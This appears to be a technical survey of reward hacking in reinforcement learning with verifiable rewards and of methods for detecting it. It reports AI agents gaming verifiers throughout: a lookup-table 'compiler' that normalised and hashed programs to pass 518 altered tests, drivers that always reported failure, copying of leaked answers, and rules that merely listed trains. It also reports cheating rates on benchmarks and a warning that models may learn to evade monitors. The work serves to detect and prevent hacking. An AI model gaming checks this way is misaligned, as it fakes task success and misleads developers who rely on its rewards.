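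In another environment, the agent wrote a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests for compiling small graphics programs expected the compilation to fail. In the three best sessions, which scored between 0.71 and 0.76, about 80% of each score came from a driver that always reported failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37, so a policy trained on these rewards would learn to stop writing honest drivers.

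An agent can reliably earn partial credit without solving the task, even when its output changes with each prompt. In a chemistry environment, the agent had to name the starting materials for a given product, and the grader measured how similar its proposal was to the true ones. Because products resemble their starting materials, returning the product unchanged scored 0.67, while genuine but wrong attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

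### Removing a floor with chance-corrected credit

Suppose the task is to decide, for each number from 1 to 100, whether it has an even number of divisors. Only perfect squares have an odd number, so the right answer is "yes" for 90 numbers and "no" for 10. A policy that always writes "yes" is right 90% of the time. A policy that tries to work out each answer, and gets 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 10 right, scores 80% and so earns less reward than the constant answer.

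Youden's J, one of the corrections that Zarov and colleagues adopted, scores the two classes separately:

J = (share of "yes" cases answered correctly) + (share of "no" cases answered correctly) − 1

The constant policy scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The policy that does the work scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and a perfect one scores 1. A policy that says "yes" with probability a without looking at the number also scores 0 on average, because it gets a fraction a of the "yes" cases and 1 − a of the "no" cases right, and a + (1 − a) − 1 = 0 for any a.

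Other formulas that look balanced can still leave a floor:

| Policy | Plain accuracy | Average of the two shares | Product of the two shares | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip (expected) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Works it out, with errors | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average of the true positive and true negative rates has to be rescaled so that 0.5 becomes zero, which gives Youden's J. If the reward is the product of the two rates, a constant answer earns nothing, but a coin flip earns a quarter of the full reward. A cryptography environment in the Avalon-M1 training set used such a product, and a simulated guesser would have scored about 12,200 there, eight times as much as a partly working reference program.

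A guesser's J is zero only on average. With only ten squares in the test, a coin flipper's J would typically be about 0.17 above or below zero. If the environment also rounds negative values up to zero, lucky guesses are still rewarded but unlucky ones aren't penalized, so the guesser gains about 0.07 per attempt on average. Adding cases to the rare class and allowing negative rewards both reduce the problem.

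The correction also requires each rollout to answer the whole set of cases. In many RLVR tasks a rollout answers one question, and J cannot be computed from a single answer. For these tasks, sampling the two classes equally often makes a constant answer wrong as often as it is right. This is more effective than increasing the reward for correct answers on the rare class, because standard GRPO cancels the increase. Multiplying all the rewards for a problem by nine also multiplies the group's standard deviation by nine, so the advantages stay the same.

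Some tests have many easy cases and a few hard ones, with no second class to balance against. For these, Zarov and colleagues scale the credit for the easy cases by the pass rate on the hard ones, so a program that fails every hard case gets no credit for the easy ones. For numeric predictions, they set the scale so that a trivial prediction, such as the mean, scores zero.

### Testing the verifier before training

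The first check, which can be run without a policy, is to submit worthless responses to the verifier and record the reward each receives. For a judge model, these responses are blank text, punctuation, opening phrases, headings, a claim that the answer is complete, and an outline of what an answer would contain. For a rule or a test suite, they are the most common reference answer, a random guess, an empty file, a program that always succeeds, one that always fails, and a copy of the input. For an agent, they also include a session that submits without doing anything.

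All of these should score close to zero. Zarov and colleagues use permanent tests to check this, so that a later change to the grader cannot raise the minimum score again unnoticed.

If empty responses to 300 problems all earn no reward, the true acceptance rate is probably below 1%. With only 30 problems, the rate could still be nearly 10%. Since judges differ so much between subjects, each subject needs its own sample.

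Unlisted strings are also worth looking for. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases whose embeddings were close to those of known openers. GPT-4o judged one of these phrases, "mental process", to be a correct answer to 16.1% of the GSM8K questions.

### What to track during training

Four measurements catch different kinds of template, and each is more useful next to the same figure for the starting model.

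A length check detects responses that have collapsed into openers, as in the run Zhao and colleagues describe. It won't detect outlines or claims of compliance, because these can be as long as a real answer.

The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model rose sharply in that same run, but not in a normal run. Developers can use a sudden rise as a cue to start reading responses.

A template check should count how many different problems a phrase appears in, because eight rollouts on one problem naturally share wording. An opening that occurs in 40 responses to 5 problems is probably specific to those problems, but if the 40 responses are to 40 problems, it is a template. Counting by problem also detects constant answers. If the policy answers 24 on 30% of the problems and 24 is the reference answer for only 2%, it is guessing 24 on many of them.

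A judge model can also look for templates if it sees many responses together. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, gave GPT-4o batches of responses from trained models and had it give one rating from 0 to 1 for odd tokens or punctuation and another for templated structure with repeated openings or closings. GPT-4o found that the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or something similar, which would not have looked strange in any single response.

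Score clusters, like the one at 28.74, don't help when the reward is only 0 or 1, so detection then has to rely on counting final answers.

### Swapping responses between problems

A suspicious response that earned reward on one problem can be tested by submitting it to the verifier as the answer to another and checking whether it earns reward again. A derivation of the divisors of 360 should fail on a question about French history, but a response like "Solution" will pass if the judge accepts it for every problem.

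The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is in effect a large swap test, though they did not propose it as a detector. They submitted the same ten strings as answers to thousands of different questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acting as the judge, would still have accepted the English word "Solution" after 69% to 91% of swaps, depending on the test set. How well the test works on the more varied templates that a policy produces during training has not yet been measured.

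The second problem must have a different reference answer. If the two problems ask how many divisors 360 and 420 have, both answers are 24, so an honest response to the first could pass on the second. It is safer to try each response on perhaps twenty problems from different subjects and count how often it passes. Each swap requires another call to the verifier, so it makes sense to start with responses that have a repeated opening or an unusual length.

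If a response still earns reward when graded against a different problem, the verifier accepts text unrelated to the problem. A response that fails this swap may still be a template or a constant answer. The outline about solid-state drives would probably fail under another question's rubric because it names wear levelling and defragmentation, even though it answers neither question. A constant "yes" earns nothing when swapped to a problem whose answer is "no", but neither would an honest "yes". Outlines therefore need regrading with quoted evidence, and constant answers need the tests on trivial policies.

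### Sparing legitimate formatting

Most repeated text in a training run is harmless. Models write "Solution" as a heading above real solutions, and many prompts require tags or a box around the final answer. A check for repeated phrases should therefore remove required formatting first, just as a copy check first removes the wording of the problem.

A response that follows a fixed template can still contain a good answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that many of the responses that began with "Unfortunately" were truthful. The opening had become habitual and earned reward whatever followed it, so it indicated a flaw in the reward without counting against any individual response. A simple way to separate the template from the answer is to delete the repeated text and grade what is left. If it still answers the question, the response should keep its reward. Whether to penalise the phrase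 itself is a separate decision that belongs with the handling of flagged responses.

*OPD Before RL* includes a detailed judge prompt for this purpose. Under this prompt, headings, summaries, completed derivations, requested advice written as instructions, and outlines whose promised content comes later do not count as gaming, nor do ordinary mistakes or weak prose. For each rubric criterion, the judge gives two verdicts: whether an ordinary grader would award the points, and whether the response still earns them once its shortcuts are ignored. If a particular passage supports the second verdict, the judge must quote it exactly and give its line number, and a script compares the quotation with the response.

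The judge may withdraw credit only when it is highly confident that the response replaced content with a shortcut, and only on the criteria affected. It does not deduct credit from a response for claiming to be complete if the response also contains a correct derivation.

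## Testing whether an answer was derived

A response that gives only the number 24 has no wording to match against the reference answer, and it looks the same whether the policy worked the number out or read it in a file. Most tests that can distinguish the two cases replace the leaked answer, cut the reasoning short or alter the problem, then check whether the policy still earns the reward.

### Replacing the leaked answer

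A developer who knows where the leak is can replace the leaked answer with a wrong one and run the policy again. If the policy now gives that wrong answer, it was copying.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used this test to label responses for a study of detectors. They placed the correct answer in front of each mathematics problem, where it looked like a question number, and trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with a verifier that checked only the final answer. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model without the leaked answers. They then tested both copies on problems preceded by the correct answer, a wrong number or no number.

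| Training | Correct number shown | No number | Wrong number shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| With leaked answers | 75.2% correct | 19.6% | 1.3% |
| Without leaked answers | 27.6% correct | 27.6% | 27.1% |

Replacing the leaked number with a wrong one shows how often the model used it. Removing the number only shows how often the model needed it. The model trained on leaks could solve about a fifth of the problems unaided but almost none when given a wrong number, so it copied even when it could have found the answer itself. A developer who only removes a leak and measures the drop in score, as in the GitHub audit by Dan and colleagues, will underestimate the copying.

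The reasoning in these responses rarely mentions the leaked answer. In one example, a model had to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube. It calculated 16 − 36 = −20, noted that this was wrong, and then said that a re-evaluation gave 24, the number in front of the problem. In another, it wrote a product that equals 96 but gave the result as 48, the leaked answer. A calculation that goes wrong and still ends on the reference answer is a good reason to run the replacement test.

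The same method works for leaks in an environment. If an error message reads "expected 24, got 18", the developer can restore the session to that point, change 24 to 27 and let the policy continue.

Each test requires at least one more rollout, and one is often too few. If a policy can solve a problem half the time, it will fail a single rerun half the time and appear to have copied, even if it derived its original answer. With five reruns, the chance that it fails all of them is about 3%. A stronger policy can also pass the test by checking the leaked answer before using it. It would reject an incorrect leaked answer of 27 and derive 24, although it might have copied 24 without deriving anything if the leaked answer had been correct.

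### Early answering

Wang and colleagues also developed a detector for cases where nobody knows about the leak. TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) assumes that using a leak takes less work than solving the problem. A policy that copies should therefore have its answer almost from the start, however much reasoning it writes afterwards. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the response's reasoning at several points, such as after each tenth of its length.
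2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Sample several answers and calculate the fraction that earn the reward. For mathematics, the experimenters sampled five. For code, they generated one program and used the fraction of tests it passed.
4. Plot that fraction against the share of the reasoning kept. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.
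5. Flag the response if its score is higher than the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

Here are three invented responses to the divisor problem, with a cut after every fifth of the reasoning and five forced answers at each cut:

| Response | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 24 at the end | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 |
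| Copies 24 from the system prompt | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Derives 24 early, then lists the divisors to check | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

The area is the sum of each interval's average height times its width of 0.2. If the starting policy averages 0.45, the test correctly clears the derivation and flags the copy, but it also wrongly flags the careful response that spent most of its length checking. This happens because TRACE measures how early the answer was available, and a leak is only one possible reason for an answer to be available early.

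The curve uses the reward for each early answer rather than whether that answer matches the final one, which matters when the verifier has other faults. In a second mathematics setting, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. One policy calculated 115,200 and then submitted −115,200. Answers forced early from such policies were also negative, so they earned the reward even when the numbers kept changing.

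Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a 72-billion-parameter judge model that read the full reasoning and decided whether it showed cheating. They report F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of hacked responses a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right.

| Policy | Leaked answer: judge | Leaked answer: TRACE | Negative numbers: judge | Negative numbers: TRACE |
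|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.755 | 0.964 | 0.830 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.660 | 0.932 | 0.528 | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.898 | 0.558 | 0.878 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.517 | 0.883 | 0.394 | 0.875 |

The paper's headline gain in mathematics is over 65%, but the gains in this table range from 15% to 122%. They are smallest for Llama-3.2-3B and largest for Qwen2.5-14B, because the judge did worse as the policy got stronger and its reasoning became more convincing. TRACE's performance also declined, but much less.

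For code, the leak was a full solution in the prompt, with instructions not to use it and to admit to cheating if the model did. On the two policies tested, a judge with 32 billion parameters scored 0.159 and 0.050, while TRACE scored 0.654 and 0.587. When the flaw was instead a verifier that accepted any program containing the word "else", the judge scored 0.457 and TRACE scored 0.593. The paper's headline figure for code seems to be based on this last result, where TRACE scored about 30% higher.

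These comparisons mix hacked responses from one model with honest responses from another, which could make detection easier than in a real run. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested policies that could both copy and answer honestly. On mathematics, TRACE reached almost 1.0 and the judge levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE stayed around 0.6 and the judge below 0.1. When only about a quarter of the training problems contained the leaked number, TRACE still rose above 0.8 once copying had begun.

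Reading the reasoning remains useful when a leak takes some work to exploit. In one experiment, the hint gave the answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. The policy took longer to learn to use these hints, but the reward eventually came close to its maximum in every version. The 72-billion-parameter judge caught 65% of the responses that used a plain hint, 90% of those that needed one step of calculation and 96% of those that needed three. Responses that used the calculated hints were easier to catch because the policy had to write out the calculation.

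TRACE can also help locate an unknown leak. Wang and colleagues split responses into groups with high and low TRACE scores, then asked a language model what was exploitable about the problems in the high-scoring group. It identified the numbers at the start of the problems. When they grouped responses by the judge's verdicts instead, the model did not find the leak.

The test takes a moderate amount of compute. Cutting the reasoning at ten points and sampling five answers at each requires 50 generations per response, but in mathematics each generation is short. Code takes more compute because every forced answer is a whole program. The developer must also be able to insert text into the model's reasoning, which is easy with a policy under training but often impossible with a commercial model.

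Easy problems are the main source of false alarms. The threshold is the average score of the starting policy, so some of that policy's responses must score above it even when they don't copy. If the starting policy already copies, the threshold is too high and the test misses later copying. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of problems known to be free of leaks, or using a percentile instead of the average.

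The test is also unsuitable for problems the model can solve without written reasoning, and for multiple-choice questions, where the model can guess early. It cannot score a response that contains no reasoning, so the experimenters had to exclude one small coding policy that had learned to skip it. They also expect that a policy penalised for high TRACE scores would learn to use the leak only after a full-length chain of reasoning, but they did not test this.

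All the leaks in these experiments were available from the start of the response. An agent that opens an answer file halfway through a session would probably have a low score before that command and a high one after it. Cutting the session just before and just after a suspicious command should therefore be more informative than the total area, but the paper doesn't cover this case.

### How predictable the answer becomes

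A test that takes less compute measures how much a piece of text helps another model predict the reference answer. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used it in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* while training a model to rewrite questions to make them easier for other models to solve. The rewriting model was rewarded when the solver answered correctly, so it could have put the answer into the question, the same risk that Labiad and colleagues faced with hints.

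The test uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a reference answer of L tokens:

perplexity of the answer = exp(−(1/L) × log P)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer after reading the question. Zhou and colleagues calculate this for the original question and for the rewritten one. Leaving out a tiny constant:

ratio = perplexity after the original question / perplexity after the rewritten question

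A ratio above 5 counts as a leak, and the rewriting model loses one point, as much as it gains for a correct answer.

For a one-token answer, the ratio is the factor by which the answer's probability rises. Suppose a model gives 24 a probability of 0.02 after reading the divisor problem, which is a perplexity of 50. A rewrite that mentions "two dozen" raises the probability to 0.5, which is a perplexity of 2. The ratio is 25, so the test flags the rewrite even though the numeral 24 never appears. A rewrite that only suggests factorising 360 might raise the probability to 0.06, which gives a ratio of 3 and passes.

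The ratio can therefore detect paraphrases that string matching misses. In one example, a question about the number of real roots had the answer 7, and three rewrites that revealed it in other words all scored well above 5. Leaving out the penalty lowered the solvers' accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points in six comparisons. Without it, validation accuracy rose quickly at first, then declined. Thresholds from 2 to 7 gave similar results.

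The test needs only one pass through a model for each text, with no generation. But the formula has two weaknesses that the paper doesn't discuss.

Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the ratio cannot exceed the answer's perplexity after the original question. In Zhou and colleagues' example, "What is 1+1?", a harmless rewrite lowered the answer's perplexity from 1.26 to 1.08. They present the low ratio of 1.17 as evidence that the test avoids false alarms on easy questions, but even a rewrite that stated the answer outright could not have scored above 1.26. The test cannot detect a leak of any one-token answer whose probability after the original question is above 0.2.

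Answer length also matters, because perplexity averages over tokens. To reach a ratio of 5, a two-token answer has to become 25 times more probable and a ten-token answer almost 10 million times more probable. Long worked solutions may contain so much predictable wording that their perplexity starts below 5, so again the test cannot flag them. The test works best on short answers that are hard to guess.

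Like the judge model that Labiad and colleagues used, the ratio would flag correct responses regardless of how the policy obtained them. It is therefore useful only for text that should not contain the answer, such as a system prompt or an error message. For such text, it would compare the answer's perplexity after the problem alone with its perplexity after the problem and the added text.

### Grading the response on an equivalent problem

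If the task asks for a rule or a program, a developer can test the submission on a changed version of the problem without running the policy again. A real solution should still work, while a list of the expected outputs should fail.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested this on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels the trains that travel east. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only that the rule gives the right direction for every listed train, so it also accepts a response that just names the eastbound trains.

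The second verifier renames every train and car but leaves colours and other properties unchanged. The rule about red cars still works, but a response containing "train0 goes east" fails because no train has that name any more. Helff and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the one with new names.

They tested 16 model configurations on 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. The table lists all the configurations that took shortcuts, together with two that did not:

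| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

On the hard puzzles, the usual verifier would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5 nano's responses, but the model found a working rule for only 3% of the puzzles. About 96% of the accepted responses were therefore hacks. That share was about 35% for GPT-5 mini at high effort and below 1% for GPT-5.

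Some of these shortcuts just listed trains. Others looked like rules but referred to individual cars by name, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. A person skimming the responses could mistake these for real rules, but they also fail when the cars are renamed.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the models trained without it took any. The table only partly supports this, because two OLMo models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts, and neither did GPT-5 mini at low effort. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

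A training experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with each check. When they trained with the usual check, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the reward from the usual check was about 3.5 points higher than the reward from the renamed one, out of a maximum of 10. When they trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run of each kind, and all the puzzles were about trains.

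The extra check takes little compute because it grades the same response again. But the response must be something that can be applied to another problem, so the check can't be used on a number such as 24. For a numerical answer, the developer would have to change the problem, perhaps by replacing 360 with 756, and sample a new response. That tests whether the policy can solve such problems but doesn't show how it got the original answer.

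A shortcut can also go undetected after the renaming. For example, a response might describe each eastbound train by a combination of properties unique to it, such as one short red car followed by a long blue one. This is still a list of examples, but it contains no names, so it would pass both checks. Testing the description on new trains that follow the same underlying rule would expose the shortcut.

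### A lookup table that passed 518 altered tests

Zarov and colleagues found an agent that had defeated this kind of check. The agent had to write a C compiler and could use the test programs, which were in its sandbox. The sandbox also contained gcc, a standard C compiler, because the finished compiler needed it for the last stages of building a program. An agent could therefore run gcc on every test program, record the outputs and submit a table of them instead of a working compiler.

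To prevent this, the environment graded submissions on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations changed only spacing and the names of variables and functions. Before searching its table, one agent's program replaced every name with the same placeholder, removed comments and spaces, and hashed what remained. An altered program then had the same hash as the original.

The table matched 518 of 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler.

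Zarov and colleagues then made changes that affected the remaining text. They wrote constants in a different form, added unnecessary brackets and inserted statements that do nothing. In C, for example, 24 can be written as 0x18 or (24). The programs still did the same thing, but the table now missed 98.6% of them.

A policy could also learn to undo these changes, since any fixed set of alterations can be reversed once known. Zarov and colleagues consider generating new programs for each build to be the complete fix. These programs take more work to produce, and the environment must calculate their expected outputs somewhere the agent cannot reach. A result like 518 out of 518 is also worth investigating even without other evidence, particularly if no honest submission comes close.

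### Tasks built to catch cheating

Some evaluations give models tasks in which cheating is possible and easy to recognise. The clearest of these tasks have no honest solution, so any success must be an error. According to NIST, the US standards institute, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

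A developer can use the same idea to find leaks in a training environment. For a few problems, the developer stores a wrong reference answer that no ordinary mistake would produce, such as 7,319 for the number of divisors of 360. A policy that submits 7,319 must have obtained it from the environment. Like a canary, the number reveals copying even if the developer doesn't know how the policy found it, and it also works when a response gives only a final answer. These rollouts should not contribute to training, since the verifier would reward the copied number and reject the right one.

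Public benchmarks now compare how often different models cheat. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts, which can include finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the security company Gray Swan, includes a measure of reward hacking among its 17 criteria. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* and the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reported these rates:

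| Developer | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5: 11% | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | not reported | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3: 39% | not reported |
| xAI | Grok: 78% | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini: 75% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek: 75% | not reported |

Anthropic's models had far lower rates than those of xAI and Google on both tests, but the rates differ between the tests. Some of the difference may come from testing different model versions, since IT Brew does not give version numbers for Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. But Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% on one test and 4.1% on the other, which a version difference cannot explain.

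Neither report describes the tasks or the scoring in enough detail to establish the reason. The tests may offer different opportunities to cheat or define cheating differently. Instructions could also matter. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work, or not to look up answers online, can sometimes keep cheating under control. A test with such an instruction would probably record lower rates.

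The number of attempts may also differ. Gray Swan's result for GPT-6.2 Astra covers 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% is a fifth of one scenario. The company must have run scenarios more than once or given partial scores.

Because of these differences, developers cannot use either rate to estimate the hacked share in their own training runs. The benchmarks are more useful for borrowing designs or comparing two versions of a model on the same tasks. Their main weakness is that a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Mazeika also warned that training in monitored environments can teach models to evade the monitors.

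### Gradient fingerprints

The tests so far use what a model writes. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* instead uses the changes that training on a response would cause in the model's weights. Its method, GRIFT, is based on the idea that copying an answer and deriving it involve different internal computations, even when the written reasoning looks equally plausible.

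For each response, GRIFT calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which the weights would have to change to make that response more likely. A gradient for the whole model would be enormous, so the method reduces it in several steps:

1. Choose the five layers of the model that change its internal representation most. In the experiments, this choice improved detection and made the calculation 3.6 times faster than using all the parameters.
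2. Attach small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to those layers and calculate the gradient for the adapters only.
3. Compress the result with a fixed random projection and scale it to length 1. The resulting list of numbers is the response's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacking. In the experiments, a language model did this reading without knowing what the loophole was.

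Each response then gets a score between 0 and 1 that depends on its distance from the two centres:

score = exp(−distance² to hacking centre) / (exp(−distance² to hacking centre) + exp(−distance² to honest centre))

If the squared distances are 0.2 to the hacking centre and 0.9 to the honest one, the score is 0.82/(0.82 + 0.41), or about 0.67. The response lies closer to the hacking cluster, but not by much.

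The experiments used the leaked numbers and code solutions from the study by Wang and colleagues, plus multiple-choice logic questions from law school admission tests. They compared detectors at intermediate stages of training, when some responses were hacked and others honest. GRIFT's F1 was about 0.8 on both code and the logic questions, and TRACE's was about 0.6 on both. A judge that read the reasoning scored about 0.1 on code and 0.4 on the logic questions.

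In mathematics, GRIFT detected copying from the earliest stages tested, before it became dominant at about step 20. In that period, TRACE scored at most 0.53 and the judge at most 0.43. TRACE scored around 0.9 on fully trained copying policies, so a developer shouldn't expect it to do as well early in a run. The comparison is probably fair to TRACE, since its first author also worked on GRIFT.

GRIFT has an advantage over the other two because a person looks at 32 responses to label the clusters. On logic questions, no leaked answer could be swapped, so GPT-5 judged which responses had reached the right option through faulty reasoning, and a high F1 means agreement with those judgements.

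The method needs access to the model's weights and a gradient calculation for every response, so a developer training the policy can use it, but an outside auditor of a closed model cannot. It also needs a reasonable mix of hacked and non-hacked responses. When more than 90% were hacked, F1 dropped because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. For the same reason, when copying is very rare, the two clusters might instead separate long responses from short ones or algebra from geometry. Reading the 16 examples from each cluster should reveal such a split, but it would not find the few copied answers.

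### Answers from memory

Replacing a leaked answer cannot detect memorisation, because a session in which the model relies on memory may contain no leaked answer to replace. Early answering may flag a memorised answer, but it cannot distinguish memorisation from a leak or an easy problem. Other tests check whether the model has seen the problem before.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) shows a model the first 60% of a benchmark problem and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. A model that reproduces the missing text has very likely seen the problem, because the opening doesn't determine the exact wording and numbers. The test needs only one short generation per problem, but it can miss a model that remembers the answer and not the question's text.

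The paper then retested claims that reinforcement learning improves mathematical ability even when the rewards are random or wrong. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, only accurate rewards helped. Gains on an old benchmark are therefore poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. To find out what a policy has learned, developers should test it on new problems.

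Problems seen only during reinforcement learning are harder to identify by asking the model to complete them, because this training rewards the model's responses and does not teach it to reproduce the question. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead use the fact that a model's solutions to a problem become more alike as it is trained on that problem. After 200 steps, the solutions to 45% of the training problems fell into at most two structural groups, compared with 22% for unseen problems.

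Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, samples many responses to one problem and compares every pair. The distance between two responses is the number of edits that separate them, counted as in the canary check, divided by the length of the longer one. The detector finds each response's distance to its closest neighbour, then averages the k smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the problem was in the training data. The method doesn't require access to weights or probabilities, but it needs many full responses per problem.

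Zhang and colleagues tested Min-kNN Distance on eight models and measured AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen training problem as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.70, with results from 0.57 to 0.80. Self-Critique, another recent detector designed for reinforcement-learning data, averaged 0.51 in the same comparison and needs more than sampled text.

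Even an AUC of 0.70 is too low to accuse a developer of training on a particular problem, and part of it may reflect differences between the seen and unseen problems. For four publicly released models, the unseen problems came mainly from competitions and other difficult collections, so they may have been harder. On those models, ordinary perplexity did almost as well as Min-kNN Distance, with an average AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.72. On four models trained specifically for such tests, perplexity fell to 0.53, close to guessing, while Min-kNN Distance scored 0.68.

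The detector is meant to check whether a model with a given benchmark score was trained on the test. It cannot find copied answers among training rollouts, because the policy has been trained on every problem there and the solutions it derives also become more alike.

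## Training methods that show the model the reference answer

In the cases so far, the reference answer mostly reached the model by mistake, but some training methods supply it on purpose. They do this because the reward at the end of a long response doesn't show which steps were good, whereas a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt can rate every token. The trained model may then learn habits that only make sense when the solution is in the prompt.

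### One step of self-distillation

In self-distillation, one model plays two roles. The student gets only the problem. The teacher is the same model with privileged information, usually the reference solution, added to its prompt. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, describe the version that *Self-Distilled Reasoner* introduced earlier the same year:

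1. The student reads the problem and writes a response of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to reason in its own way. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's response, it gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. The student's probabilities at the same positions, without the reference, provide the comparison.
4. A loss measures the gap between the two.
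5. An update changes the student's weights to shrink the gap. The teacher keeps its starting weights.

For a response of T tokens, the loss is:

loss = (1/T) × sum over positions of [sum over tokens v of P_teacher(v) × log(P_teacher(v) / P_student(v))]

The inner sum is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. To reduce it, training raises or lowers the student's score for each token in proportion to P_teacher(v) − P_student(v). The loss doesn't use the verifier's result, so it treats responses with right and wrong answers alike.

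Suppose the student has worked out the divisors of 360 and written "The answer is 24, which matches the". These are invented probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Push on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| formula | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| count | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| reference | 0.01 | 0.50 | +0.49 |

The teacher has a reference in its prompt, so "reference" is a sensible continuation for it. The student's prompt has no reference, but the loss still pushes the student toward the word, even if it has never generated it. GRPO, by contrast, can reinforce only words that the policy has sampled. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* caps how much any one word can add to the loss, which weakens the push in extreme cases like this one but doesn't affect milder cases that stay under the cap.

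A related method, SDPO, gives the teacher feedback from the environment, such as an error message, instead of a solution. That feedback can still contain the answer, as in "expected 24, got 18".

### Citing a solution that isn't there

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this result, in which a self-distilled model cited a reference solution although its prompt contained none. The model had to decide whether a sample's mean price was within a dollar of the population's. It wrote that "the reference solution" used nine values, so it would assume nine prices. Later it wrote that the reference solution's answer was "No", which contradicted the model's own calculation.

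The model had no hidden text to copy, so comparing the response with the session would find no copied text. The model must have recalled the "No" from memory or made it up. The phrase is evidence of how the model was trained, but it provides little evidence of where this answer came from.

Such references became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Yang and colleagues also tried narrower versions of the loss, but leakage rose in every version. It was worst when the student had to match only the teacher's most probable token, and mildest when the loss covered only the student's most probable token.

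They explain this with a theorem:

self-distillation loss = loss against the average teacher + information the student cannot have

The average teacher is the teacher's prediction averaged over all the reference solutions a problem might come with. A student that cannot see the reference can do no better than match this average. For example, suppose half the possible solutions to the divisor problem start by factorising and half start by listing pairs. The teacher gives the first word of a factorisation a probability of 0.9 when it sees the first kind of solution and 0.1 when it sees the second. The student's best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.37 at that word. Training keeps pushing the student to reduce this remaining loss, which it can do only by memorising which solution belongs to which problem.

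That account explains memorisation convincingly, but it doesn't explain why a student writes "the reference solution says". Every teacher prompt contains a reference, so a teacher may write the phrase no matter which solution it has. The average teacher would then write it too, and a student that reached the theorem's ideal would write it as often as the average teacher does. A developer therefore needs both a text search for the phrase and new problems to expose memorised solutions.

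### When the informed model writes the response

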